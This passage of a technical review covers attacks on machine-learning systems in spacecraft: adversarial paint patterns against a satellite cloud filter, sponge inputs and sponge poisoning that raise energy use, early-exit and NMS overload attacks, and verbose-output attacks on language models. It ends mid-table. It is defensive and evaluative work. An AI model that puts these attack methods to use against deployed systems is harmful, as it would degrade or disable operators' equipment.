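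Onboard cloud filters are an unusually simple target for an attacker. If the filter labels a clear image as cloudy, the satellite deletes it or never sends it, and the operators may have no reason to suspect an attack. Du, Law and colleagues designed an attack of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*. They rebuilt the type of filter that flew on ESA's Φ-Sat-1 and trained it on images from Sentinel-2, a European mission that records 13 bands of visible and infrared light.

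The filter uses only three of these bands, which keeps it under 5 MB, small enough to fit on the satellite's computer. It classified 95% of test images correctly and mistook 2.5% of clear ones for cloudy. The attack assumes the attacker knows the whole network, which is plausible because the designers of the original filter published its details.

The team wanted a pattern that someone could paint on the ground. They measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light, adjusted the results for sunlight and converted them to Sentinel-2's bands. A program then searched for the mixture of paints at each point that would minimise

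L = Ψ + αΦ + βΩ

Ψ is low when the filter detects cloud with high confidence, Φ is low when the colours are close to real paints, and Ω is low when the pattern looks to a person like part of the landscape. The weights α and β set how much Φ and Ω count. During the search, the program rotated and moved the pattern and varied its brightness to imitate changing conditions.

The team digitally added the finished pattern to 400 clear scenes that the program had not used in its search. The filter had labelled all of these scenes correctly without the pattern.

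| Limits on the pattern | Scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Mixtures of the measured paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to single paints | 19% |
| Close to single paints and camouflaged against hills | 28% |
| Close to single paints and camouflaged against desert | 37% |

Even the most restricted pattern hid 63% of the scenes while covering less than 4% of each image. On the ground, that pattern would be a 2 by 2 km square in a scene of about 10 by 10 km. Groups of four or six smaller squares worked much less well, leaving 62 to 87% of the scenes labelled clear. The team could not afford to paint the full pattern and could not direct a satellite to photograph it, so they tested the attack only digitally. Dirt, haze and uneven ground might weaken a real pattern, and other satellites would still see the area.

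Using only three bands left the filter more vulnerable than using a small network did. The original filter still correctly labelled 19% of the attacked scenes as clear. When the team doubled the size of the network, one version labelled 38% correctly and another 25%. When they used all 13 bands, the figure rose to 96%. They suggest that cloud is harder to imitate in 13 bands at once than in three. A filter with more bands needs more computing power, so in this case the small computer did limit the defence. The larger filters were also slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

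Later research has tested similar disguises on other tasks. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes FogFool, a method that adds fog-like patterns to satellite images so that a network misclassifies the scene. On one dataset, 83.74% of its attacks also worked on networks not used to design them. The patterns survived JPEG compression and filtering better than those of other methods, probably because they spread over the whole image instead of consisting of fine noise. However, an attacker would first need a way to alter a satellite's images.

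### Misjudging another spacecraft's position

A spacecraft that docks with another or catches debris has to know the other object's position and orientation, together called its pose. A neural network can estimate the pose from camera images. Its output is a set of numbers instead of a label, so the size of an error matters. A slight error may be harmless at long range but could cause a collision just before contact.

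Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*, compared three attacks on a pose estimator. The attack that used optimisation to search for the most effective change worked better than both a repeated version of FGSM and an attack that used a second network to generate the changes. They also examined defences and found the estimator remained vulnerable.

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) reports more success in recognising attacks than Khadka and colleagues had in resisting them. The paper uses FGSM to mislead a pose estimator and trains a second network to recognise the altered images. The second network detected 99.21% of attacks on computer-generated images and 96.29% on laboratory images. These rates apply to FGSM, a simple attack, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try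 to fool both networks at once.

A detector of this kind only raises an alarm, and the spacecraft still needs a correct pose. The team leave that problem to future work, along with how an attacker could alter the images physically. An attacker with no malicious software on board would have to change how the target spacecraft looks, for example with markings or light, and neither study tested this.

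### Wrong answers and late answers

Thummala and colleagues give an example involving debris, in which the designers of an onboard model have chosen speed over accuracy because the spacecraft has little time to react. The attacker uses jamming or false signals to change how objects appear to the spacecraft's sensors, so that identifying them correctly would take more computing than the model can do.

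The example assumes that the spacecraft has only moments to decide. Two objects in low orbit can approach each other at 10 km per second, so a sensor that detects debris 50 km away gives five seconds' warning. But operators usually plan avoidance manoeuvres hours or days ahead, using orbits measured from the ground. The example is more realistic for a spacecraft that is working close to another and has to rely on its own sensors.

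The example also combines two different kinds of failure, a wrong answer and an overloaded computer. Most image networks perform a fixed sequence of operations. The number of multiplications in a standard convolutional layer is

N = H × W × C₁ × C₂ × K²

where *H* and *W* are the height and width of the layer's output, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of input and output channels, and *K* is the width of the small window that the layer slides across the image. With an output of 128 by 128, 16 input channels, 32 output channels and a window of 3 by 3, the layer performs about 75 million multiplications. None of these numbers depends on what the image shows, although chips that skip zeros can cause small differences in the work.

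A small network performs a fixed number of steps, so it can't spend longer on a difficult object. It gives its answer on time, but the answer may be wrong. This supports Thummala and colleagues' argument about errors, but not their claim that the same input would overload the computer. For example, an altered image given to the cloud network on CogniSAT-6 could make the satellite point at the wrong strip of ground, but it shouldn't make the network miss its 6-second limit.

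Software that checks each detected object in turn is not the only kind that an input can delay. Some networks stop early when they are confident, so a doubtful input takes them longer. A system can also combine fixed networks in a way that makes the total work vary. In a cascade, a small model handles every image and passes doubtful cases to a large one. If the small model takes *T*ₛ seconds, the large one takes *T*ₗ seconds and a share *p* of images goes to the large one, the average time per image is

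T = Tₛ + p × Tₗ

Suppose the small model takes 0.2 seconds per image, the large one takes 3 seconds, and 5% of ordinary images are doubtful and need both models. The average time is then 0.35 seconds per image. An attacker who makes every image look doubtful raises it to 3.2 seconds, about nine times as much, although neither model does more work per image than its designers planned. For a single image, the amplification factor is 16, because a typical image needs only the small model.

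The same can happen with an attack detector for docking if each alarm starts a slower analysis. A designer can set a time limit and keep the small model's answer when time runs out. This prevents the delay, but the spacecraft then acts on an answer that its software had marked as doubtful.

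## Inputs that make a neural network do more work

An ordinary image network does the same work on every picture of a given size, but the amount of work varies if engineers add a shortcut that saves work on typical inputs. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, some networks stop early once their confidence score is high enough, and language models stop writing when they produce an end marker. An attacker can look for inputs on which the shortcut fails. With skipped zeros and early stopping, the attacker can at most undo the savings, so a designer can calculate the worst case in advance.

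### Zeros that a chip can skip

Most image networks pass each intermediate value *x* through a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Many neural networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero. The share of zeros among the activations is the activation sparsity, and the share of other values is the density. A zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, so a suitable chip can skip the multiplication and avoid storing and fetching the value. Avoiding a fetch saves far more energy than avoiding a multiplication. In a simulation for *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues assumed that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules and a multiplication takes 3.7.

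Suppose 60% of a network's activations are zero on ordinary images. A chip that skips zeros then processes only the other 40%. If an attacker finds an image on which only 50% are zero, the chip does 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 times the usual work. An image that produced no zeros would raise the work to 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times the usual amount, which is the maximum. A chip that doesn't skip zeros does the same amount of work for all of these images.

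Many computers don't skip multiplications by zero. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU software generally multiplies by scattered zeros like any other number, so the attack should add no operations on a Jetson module running such software. Some phone chips do skip zeros. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites Samsung's Exynos 9820, which reaches 2.1 TOPS on a network with no zero weights and 6.9 TOPS on one where 75% of the weights are zero. That is 3.3 times as fast, compared with four times if skipping zeros worked perfectly. An attacker who controls only the input can't remove these zeros, because the weights stay the same for every image. Engineers therefore need to know whether their chip skips zeros in the weights, in the activations (the values computed from the input), or in both.

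### The search for sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues called inputs designed to use a lot of energy and time "sponge examples". They searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a pool of random images or sentences and measures how much energy or time the network needs to process each one. It keeps the tenth that need the most and combines pairs of them into new candidates. For images, it takes some pixels from one parent and the rest from the other. For text, it joins the left part of one sentence to the right part of another. It then changes some pixels or words at random and repeats the process. An attacker who knows the network can estimate the energy or time from its operations, while one who doesn't can measure the response time or the energy used.

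For image networks with known weights, the team also used a gradient method called L-BFGS to minimise

−Σ ‖aₗ‖₂

Here *a*ₗ stands for all the activations in layer *l*, and ‖*a*ₗ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The method makes the activations larger overall, which is meant to leave fewer of them at zero.

Language models turned out to be much easier to slow down, mainly because an attacker can give them more tokens to process without adding characters to the text. Tokens are common words or pieces of words. A familiar word may need only one token, but an unfamiliar word is split into several. In an example from *Sponge Examples*, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, a misspelling of it becomes seven, and 16 characters of letters and slashes become 16. A translation model also runs again for every token it writes, and each run depends on all the tokens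 so far. Longer token sequences in the input and output therefore multiply the work.

The table gives the cost of short inputs to four translation models on a GPU, relative to ordinary sentences of the same length.

| Translation task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 2.7 times | 4.3 times | 3.9 times |
| English to German, older model | 1.6 times | 27.8 times | 24.2 times |
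| English to German, newer model | 1.4 times | 30.8 times | 26.5 times |
| English to Russian | 2.8 times | 26.4 times | 22.9 times |

Random text already raised the energy use of all four models, so an attacker can cause some extra work without any search. The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service with 50-character inputs, guided only by its response times. The slowest reply took about 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. This 6,000-fold slowdown is a maximum, and the team could not see how the service worked. They suspected that it stored earlier answers for reuse. Even on their own equipment, time and energy sometimes differed by a factor of 10 between two similar servers.

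Some of the attacks heated the GPU enough that it automatically slowed down, and a few crashed its driver software. Slowing down reduced the power draw but lengthened the task so much that total energy use rose. A spacecraft computer that slows down to avoid overheating could face the same trade-off, although its cooling works differently.

### Why image networks resist

Sponge examples raised the energy use of seven image classifiers by only 1 to 3% compared with ordinary photographs. Shumailov and colleagues obtained these figures from a simulated chip that skips multiplications by zero. The simulator did not estimate running time, and the differences on a real GPU were too small to observe reliably. The classifiers included MobileNetV2, which was designed for battery-powered devices.

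ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, shows why the effect is so small. The attack raised the density of values that come straight out of a ReLU by 15%, from 0.596 to 0.685. But the network also handles many other values, few of which are zero, so density across all values rose by only about 3%, from 0.869 to 0.896. The simulated energy rose by the same proportion.

The savings an attacker could undo were also small. On ordinary photographs, skipping zeros cut the seven networks' simulated energy use by 13 to 29%. Removing every zero would raise energy use by 15% in the network that saved least and 41% in the one that saved most. Shumailov and colleagues calculated that no image could do this, because some values stay at zero for all possible inputs.

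*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) reports that Phantom Sponges' designers first tried to slow down an object detector's network itself and failed. Their attack instead overloads the detector's box-removal step.

### A disputed result and a simpler attack

Two teams tried to repeat the image attacks, with different results. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, reimplemented both search methods and obtained densities close to the published ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for L-BFGS. Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, report that they failed to reproduce the original results, but they give no figures, so it is unclear what went wrong. They also report that the complete code was not public,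 whereas Shumailov and colleagues had stated that they released their attack code, examples and simulator.

The successful reproduction is also only approximate. In Müller and Quiring's tests, which measured density and not energy, the attacks raised density by only about 0.03 to 0.08 above that of ordinary photographs, so a discrepancy of 0.038 is as large as some of the effects. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because neither team claims that such images have a large effect on energy use, and te Lintelo and colleagues repeat the original estimate of at most 3% for image classifiers.

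Müller and Quiring also explained what the attacks were doing. The images from both searches consisted mostly of flat areas of nearly uniform colour. A convolutional layer responds to patterns such as edges, so on a flat area its outputs all lie close to zero. Many networks then apply batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales these outputs with numbers fixed in training. For a positive scaling factor γ, the result is positive whenever the layer's output exceeds the threshold

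θ = μ − βs/γ

where μ and *s* are the average and standard deviation recorded during training and β is the shift. In common networks this threshold is more often negative than positive. Values that cluster around zero therefore tend to lie above it, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. A detailed image produces a wider spread of values, many of which fall below the threshold and become zero.

An attacker can find images that make a network do more work without a long search. Müller and Quiring generated images whose pixels varied only slightly around a single brightness, and separately picked the photographs that produced the fewest zeros from a large collection. On ResNet-18, the nearly uniform images reached a density (the share of nonzero values) of 0.710 after the ReLU, compared with 0.592 for ordinary photographs and 0.672 for the better of the two older attacks. The older methods took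 23 to 136 minutes per image, while the new ones took less than 8 seconds. Images that produced few zeros in one network usually did so in others, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target.

Open sea and unbroken cloud are also nearly uniform, so a satellite probably takes many images that produce fewer zeros in the network, even without an attacker. An operator whose chip skips zeros could measure its energy use on such scenes before launch, and a sponge image would then add little to the highest energy use measured. Retraining the network might also recover some of the energy saved by skipping zeros. After Müller and Quiring retrained ResNet-18 on 2,510 uniform photographs, its sparsity on other uniform photographs rose by 4.5% on average.

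### Spiking networks

The energy use of a spiking neural network depends far more on its input. Its neurons communicate through short pulses called spikes. Each neuron adds up the spikes it receives, gradually loses part of the total, and fires a spike of its own when the total reaches a threshold. On specialised chips such as Intel's Loihi, a neuron that doesn't fire requires almost no work. Engineers often pair these networks with event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures.

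Each spike triggers one synaptic operation for every connection leaving the neuron. To estimate the energy of an inference, Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiply the number of synaptic operations by a published figure for the first Loihi chip:

energy = synaptic operations × 23.6 picojoules

They tested two attacks on three networks: one for recognising handwritten digits filmed by an event camera, one for spoken digits, and one for hand gestures. The first attack calculates a separate change for every input. It raised the number of synaptic operations to between 1.5 and 2.6 times the normal level, and the networks still gave the same answer for at least 98% of inputs. These calculations take a lot of computing, so the attack may be too slow for a live stream of data.

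The second attack applies one fixed pattern, calculated beforehand in about a minute, to every input. At selected points in the data, the pattern turns an event into no event, or the reverse. It raised the number of operations to between 1.09 and 1.24 times normal and changed more of the networks' answers than the first attack did. Raptis and Stratigopoulos consider it the more realistic threat because the attacker has to insert the pattern only once, for example through altered camera software. They also suggest inserting it with a fixed light in the camera's view. Altered software is more plausible for a satellite in low orbit, because a light on the ground would move across the image unless the satellite kept turning to follow it.

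Both attacks assume the attacker knows the network's weights. The energy figures come from operation counts, not measurements on a chip, and the formula leaves out the power a chip draws when no neuron fires. The highest estimate is an extra 13.24 millijoules per inference, for the gesture network, which normally uses about 9. At one inference per second, that would add about 0.32 watt-hours a day, or an average of 13 milliwatts. This would be negligible for a satellite with a few watts available. The extra energy use would matter more on a sensor with a tiny battery, or if the network ran hundreds of times per second.

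NASA's TechEdSat-13, a small satellite launched in January 2022, carried a spiking chip, Intel's Loihi, as a technology demonstration. The attacks used recordings of digits and gestures, so their effect on a network that processes satellite data is unknown.

### Models altered to use more energy

An attacker who can change the model instead of its inputs can make every inference more expensive. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) introduced a way to do this during training. Training normally reduces a network's error *L*. The attacker changes the goal for a share of the training examples, so that the program reduces

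L − λE

where *E* estimates how many activations are not zero and λ sets how much this counts. The trained network then has fewer zeros on ordinary images and often remains nearly as accurate.

Training can't use a simple count of non-zero values, because the count jumps between whole numbers and gives no usable gradient. The method replaces it with a smooth estimate, in which each activation φ contributes

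φ² ÷ (φ² + σ)

With σ at 0.0001, an activation of zero contributes 0, one of 0.01 contributes 0.5 and one of 0.1 contributes 0.99. The 2022 paper also tried the sum-of-squares measure that Shumailov and colleagues used in their search. That measure increased the size of the active values but not their number, which may help explain why sponge images had so little effect.

The attacker needs to control only a few of the updates during training. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2025), in a later version of the paper, consider this likely when a developer outsources training or when several parties train a model together. Satellites that learn from one another's updates would be an example of the second case. Cinà and colleagues also found that repairing an altered network by further training would take too many resources for most users.

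Te Lintelo and colleagues designed SkipSponge, an attack that works on a trained network without retraining it. It changes only the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. The attacker passes a small set of images through the network and finds the biases whose outputs are mostly negative, since a ReLU would turn those outputs into zeros. The attack then raises each of these biases in small steps, starting in the first layers, where there are the most activations. It undoes the last step if accuracy falls below a chosen limit or energy use goes down. For one network, five images were enough to raise energy use by 3.3%.

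Te Lintelo and colleagues used the simulator from *Sponge Examples* to compare both attacks. The table gives accuracy after each attack, then the rise in the energy measure.

| Network and images | Original accuracy | Sponge poisoning | SkipSponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten types of object | 91% | 86%, +32.6% | 89%, +4.0% |
| VGG-16, road signs | 88% | 74%, +25.8% | 83%, +6.5% |
| VGG-16, 200 types of object | 55% | 44%, +38.6% | 50%, +3.3% |
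| ResNet-18, ten types of object | 92% | 91%, +22.6% | 87%, +3.0% |
| ResNet-18, road signs | 93% | 92%, +13.6% | 88%, +3.6% |
| ResNet-18, 200 types of object | 57% | 54%, +24.8% | 52%, +1.4% |

The ResNet-18 results are the most worrying because sponge poisoning raised energy use by 14 to 25% while lowering accuracy by only one to three percentage points. With VGG-16, accuracy fell enough for an ordinary test to expose the attack. SkipSponge lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about five points and raised its energy use by less than 4%. It worked better on networks that compress and rebuild an image, raising their energy use by 9 to 13%. Its main advantages for an attacker are that it needs little data and changes the network less than sponge poisoning does.

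SkipSponge also leaves the size of the model file unchanged, so defenders can't detect it by checking file size. Changes in the network's activations are easier to see. In one VGG-16 network, sponge poisoning made more than 99% of the activations in some layers positive, while SkipSponge sometimes raised the share of positive activations in a layer by only a few percentage points. Defenders can look for such changes or prune the network. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) proposes pruning for models that process sensor data.

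Both attacks work only on chips that save energy by skipping calculations with zeros. Their effect also depends on the network's activation function. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with a version that lets small negative values through, energy use approached its maximum even without an attack, which left an attacker almost no saving to remove.

Most of these results come from a simulator, but Wang and colleagues tested sponge poisoning on phones. They trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, which are designed for mobile devices, and ran them on processors of different generations. They report a significant rise in energy use on ordinary images. Newer processors with built-in accelerators appeared more vulnerable than older ones, which is consistent with the attack removing an energy saving that the older processors never had. Phone processors are closer to small onboard computers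 than the servers used in other studies, but the test images were tiny pictures of everyday objects.

An attacker could also alter a network that is already running. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe an earlier attack, EOS, that flips a few stored bits in a spiking network to lower its neurons' thresholds, so that they fire more often. It uses Row-Hammer, a technique that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attacker would need to run software on the same computer. Radiation in orbit also flips bits, but at random, so it would rarely hit the few that have this effect.

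### Networks that stop early

A network with early exits can give an answer before it has run all its layers. It has extra outputs after some of the earlier layers. Each one produces an answer with a confidence score, and the network stops if the score is high enough. Easy images therefore go through fewer layers than difficult ones.

Suppose a network has three exits, which cost 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 times as much computation as the full network. If 70% of ordinary images leave at the first exit, 20% at the second and 10% at the last, the average cost is

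0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.34

An attacker who makes every image go through the whole network raises the average work per image from 0.34 of a full pass to 1, about 2.9 times as much. No attack on the exits can raise the average further. An image that would have left at the first exit takes 5 times as much work. Unlike attacks on activation sparsity, this attack doesn't depend on a special chip, because it makes the network run more layers.

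A designer can use the same calculation to see which limits are at risk. If the full network takes 5 seconds on CogniSAT-6's processor and the deadline is 6 seconds, an attack on the early exits can't make the result late, but it can still use nearly three times the planned energy. If the full network takes 8 seconds and the designer relied on most images exiting early, an attacker can make the satellite miss its target.

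Researchers have attacked early exits and several similar shortcuts. The table draws on a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), *Energy-Latency Attacks*.

| Attack | Shortcut in the network | What the attacker tries to do | Knowledge of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILFO (2020) | Skips some layers | Make it run as many layers as possible | Full |
| DeepSloth (2021) | Stops at early exits | Keep inputs from leaving early | Full |
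| GradAuto (2022) | Skips layers and parts of layers | Make it run more of both | Full |
| EREBA (2022) | Adapts its computation to the input | Raise an estimate of energy use | None |
| AntiNODE (2023) | Takes large steps when solving an equation | Force smaller steps | Full, but works on similar networks |
| SlowFormer (2024) | Drops unimportant parts of an image | Make it keep those parts | Full |
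| QuantAttack (2025) | Uses fewer bits where possible | Force it to use more bits | Full, but works on similar networks |

ILFO and DeepSloth exploit different kinds of decisions in a network. In the networks that ILFO attacks, each layer has a small switch, called a gate, that controls whether it runs. The attacker alters an image so that more gates open. DeepSloth lowers the confidence at the exits, so the network keeps running. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, DeepSloth can also use a single pattern that works on many images. This is easier than calculating a change for each image, since the attacker doesn't have to see the image first.

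The attacker in EREBA is closer to an outsider, because they work from an estimate of energy use and don't need the network's weights. To attack a satellite this way, they would still need to learn how its energy use varies with the input, and someone who only places objects on the ground would have no way to do that.

Attackers can also alter training so that the finished network fails to stop at its early exits. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list two such attacks, one of which, EfficFrog, requires control over only part of the training. The experiments in the survey's table used standard collections of photographs and everyday images, so they don't show how often a network for satellite images would fail to stop early.

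DeepSloth also applies to a network split between two computers. A small device runs the first layers and answers easy inputs, while a cloud server runs the remaining layers for harder ones. A satellite and its ground station could share a network in the same way. An attack that prevents early exits would then use up radio time as well as computing, because the satellite would have to send intermediate results to the ground for every image it couldn't classify confidently.

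Suppose a satellite takes 100 images between contacts and must send 0.5 MB for each one that doesn't leave at the onboard exit. If 30 images are usually too doubtful to leave there, it sends 15 MB, well within the roughly 38 MB that HYPSO-1 can send in a five-minute contact. If an attacker makes all 100 images doubtful, the satellite must send 50 MB, and 24 images have to wait for another contact. The work on board hardly changes, so monitoring only the processor would miss the attack.

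### Answers that go on too long

The Gemma 3 model that searched images on the satellite YAM-9 is a language model, so it generates one token at a time. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit the operator has set.

The time and energy needed to write an answer therefore grow with its length. Gu and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear in the number of output steps, although each step also takes somewhat more time and energy as the text gets longer, because the model has to read more stored data from memory. Suppose an onboard computer draws 15 watts and writes 10 tokens per second. An answer of 40 tokens takes 4 seconds and 60 joules. If an attacker makes the model continue for 2,000 tokens, the answer takes 200 seconds and 3,000 joules, or about 0.8 watt-hours. One request then uses 50 times as much time and energy, a far larger increase than early exits or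 skipped zeros allow.

An attacker can sometimes make a model write more by altering an image instead of writing the request. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list such attacks on systems that describe pictures. One of them, Verbose Images (2024), can also affect models other than the one used to design the image. To use it against a satellite, an attacker would have to change the image data on board or create a similar effect with a pattern on the ground. The experiments used ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether such a pattern would work despite haze, changing light and the satellite's coarse view.

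Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can generate much more text. Gu and colleagues cite a report in which one harmless-looking request made a model produce tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. An image search like the one on YAM-9 needs only a short answer, so an operator could limit the output to a few dozen tokens. An onboard assistant that plans observations or explains faults would need a higher limit, and an attacker could make the model use all of it.

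## Overloading object detection and tracking

An onboard model that looks for ships or aircraft has to locate each one in an image. Most detectors do this with a network that performs the same arithmetic on every image, followed by software that cleans up the network's output. The clean-up takes longer when the network outputs more possible objects, so an attacker can slow the detector by filling an image with false objects, even though the network does no extra work. If the satellite also tracks objects from one image to the next, the false objects can build up and slow it further.

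### How a detector removes duplicate boxes

Most of the published attacks target YOLO, a family of fast detectors. A typical YOLO detector works in five steps:

1. The network proposes candidate boxes all over the image, each with a position, a size, a confidence score and a score for every type of object. YOLOv5 proposes up to about 25,000 boxes, and the newer YOLOv8 about 8,000.
2. A filter deletes the boxes with low confidence, for example below 0.25.
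3. The software sorts the remaining boxes by confidence.
4. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes overlapping boxes around the same object.
5. The software cuts the list to a maximum length and passes it on.

NMS measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted 2 pixels to the side, share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.45, NMS keeps the box with the higher confidence score and deletes the other. If the shift is 5 pixels, the IoU is 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33, and NMS keeps both.

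Common versions of NMS compare every box with every other box. For *n* boxes, the number of comparisons is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

| Boxes that pass the filter | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 8,000 | 31,996,000 |
| 25,000 | 312,487,500 |

Ten times as many boxes require about a hundred times as many comparisons. The filter normally keeps the number of boxes low. For example, an image of five ships with 20 boxes around each leaves 100 boxes. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, which a computer makes almost instantly.

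At first, running time rises more slowly than this count because a GPU makes many comparisons at once. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), the time grows with the square of the number of boxes only above a certain threshold. The GPU filters, sorts and compares the boxes, but the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, deletes the duplicates, so data on each box must move between the two chips.

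The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack that raised the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression (NMS) from 101 to about 19,000. This required roughly 36,000 times as many comparisons, but the time per image on a desktop GPU rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

### Filling an image with false candidates

To add work, an attacker has to raise the confidence of boxes that the filter would normally delete. An earlier attack, Daedalus, did this to spoil a detector's results, while *Phantom Sponges* (2022) does it to slow the detector down. It uses a single pattern of small pixel changes that works on many different images and adds "phantom" objects while the detector still finds most of the real ones.

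The phantom detections still appear in the final list, and the paper leaves their removal to future work. It reports a substantial rise in YOLO's processing time. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the paper's test images were driving scenes and traffic signs.

*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) changed the attack so that the false boxes overlap less, which increased NMS time on the small version of YOLOv5 by up to 550%. The whole detector slowed down by less, because NMS is only one of its steps.

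*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler calculation than Phantom Sponges, which needs a lot of computing to work out how changes to the image affect the overlap between every pair of boxes. Chen and colleagues found that NMS time depends almost entirely on how many boxes go in, rather than how many survive, so their attack aims only to produce as many confident boxes as possible. On an Nvidia Jetson NX, it made YOLOv5 take up to ten times as long to process an image.

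Another test used the Jetson Orin NX, the module that flies on the satellite MOI-1A. *Can't Slow Me Down* reports that a detector under attack processed 13 images per second, while a version trained to resist such attacks processed 43. The test took place on the ground and did not use satellite images.

An attacker often has to choose between slowing the detector and staying hidden. The attack that raised the number of boxes to 19,000 increased the processing time to 41.4 milliseconds per image, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. Under a milder version, the detector still found 64% of them, but each image took only 24.0 milliseconds.

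An attacker who can alter the model itself can slow it down without special images. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites an experiment in which flipping 31 bits in a detector's stored numbers raised its running time by up to 71.6 milliseconds, to 20.4 times the normal value. It also cites a detector trained to slow down only when an image contains a certain trigger. Either change could reach a spacecraft in a model file before launch.

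### A test of whether the attacks are practical

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), an independent team, found in *Latency NMS Attacks* that these attacks do much less harm in realistic conditions. They built a test framework, EVADE, and applied it to the four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and Beyond PhantomSponges. They used seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three file formats, 8-bit versions of the models, three datasets and three defences, and generated 114 sets of attacked images.

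The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between different sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model the target runs. The fixed patterns from Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges also failed on a new dataset, even when both datasets showed roads. The attacks still worked after a change of file format, and Overload also worked on models quantised to 8-bit numbers, so quantisation alone is not a reliable defence.

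The team timed NMS on each platform with increasing numbers of artificial boxes and compared the results with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a GPU, no YOLO model could produce enough boxes to exceed these limits. On a CPU, YOLOv5's 25,000 boxes could make NMS take 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's 8,000 took less than half a second. This fits the fact that comparisons grow with the square of the number of boxes, so 25,000 boxes need almost ten times as many as 8,000.

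All three defences brought the number of final detections back close to normal, but this doesn't prove that they saved time. One defence limited the number of final detections. The software's default limit is 300, but the designers of the four attacks had set it to 30,000. With a limit of 300, the attacked images still produced 152 to 300 detections. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit to 10, the attacked images produced 6 to 8, close to the 5 that ordinary images produced under the same limit.

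A limit on the final list can't reduce the work of NMS, because the software applies it after NMS has finished. If 8,000 boxes pass the filter, NMS makes up to 32 million comparisons whether the list then keeps 300 boxes or 10. A limit on the boxes that enter NMS would reduce the work, but the software set that limit at 30,000, more than any of these models could produce. A shorter final list does help any program that receives it, such as a tracker.

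Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that NMS attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". Gu and colleagues, who have published attacks of this kind, conclude more narrowly in their survey that each reported slowdown holds only for a particular combination of attack, model and settings. They point out that EVADE covers one family of detectors and that its hardware result combines separate measurements instead of timing each attack on each platform. EVADE also left out an attack that creates false objects without knowledge of the model. That attack worked on several detectors, including a commercial Google service, but its designers did not measure how much it slowed a device.

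For a spacecraft, it matters most whether NMS runs on a GPU or a CPU. A satellite with a Jetson module can run NMS on the module's GPU, where EVADE found little risk. Many low-power AI accelerators support only a fixed set of network operations, so a satellite with one would probably run NMS on its CPU. A radiation-hardened CPU may also be much slower than the CPUs tested.

### False objects that stay in memory

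A tracker follows each object from one video frame to the next. It predicts where every known object should be in the new frame, usually with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates from past motion. It then looks for the best set of matches between these predictions and the new detections. An unmatched detection can start a new track, while the tracker keeps an unmatched track in memory for a while because the object may only have passed behind something.

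With *M* tracks and *N* detections, the tracker has to compare up to *M* × *N* pairs. Finding the best matches can take even longer, and in the worst case the time grows with the cube of the larger number. False detections increase *N* immediately and *M* in later frames, because each can start a track that persists.

Limiting detections per frame doesn't stop an attacker from overloading the tracker. Suppose a detector passes on at most 500 detections per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames. An attacker could in theory fill the tracker's memory with about 15,000 tracks. Each frame would then need up to 500 × 15,000 = 7.5 million comparisons, versus about 400 for a scene with 20 real objects.

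SlowTrack, an attack from 2024, alters video frames so that the detector reports many false objects, which start new tracks. It then makes the objects reappear before the tracker deletes their tracks. ByteTrack, the tracker it targets, makes this easier because it requires high-confidence detections to start a track but accepts low-confidence ones to continue it.

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin while testing a defence that limits the tracker's workload. The tests used a YOLO detector, ByteTrack and videos of pedestrians. The table gives the results for one video without the defence.

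| Measure | Ordinary video | Attacked video |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tracks in memory | 20.5 | 1,677.7 |
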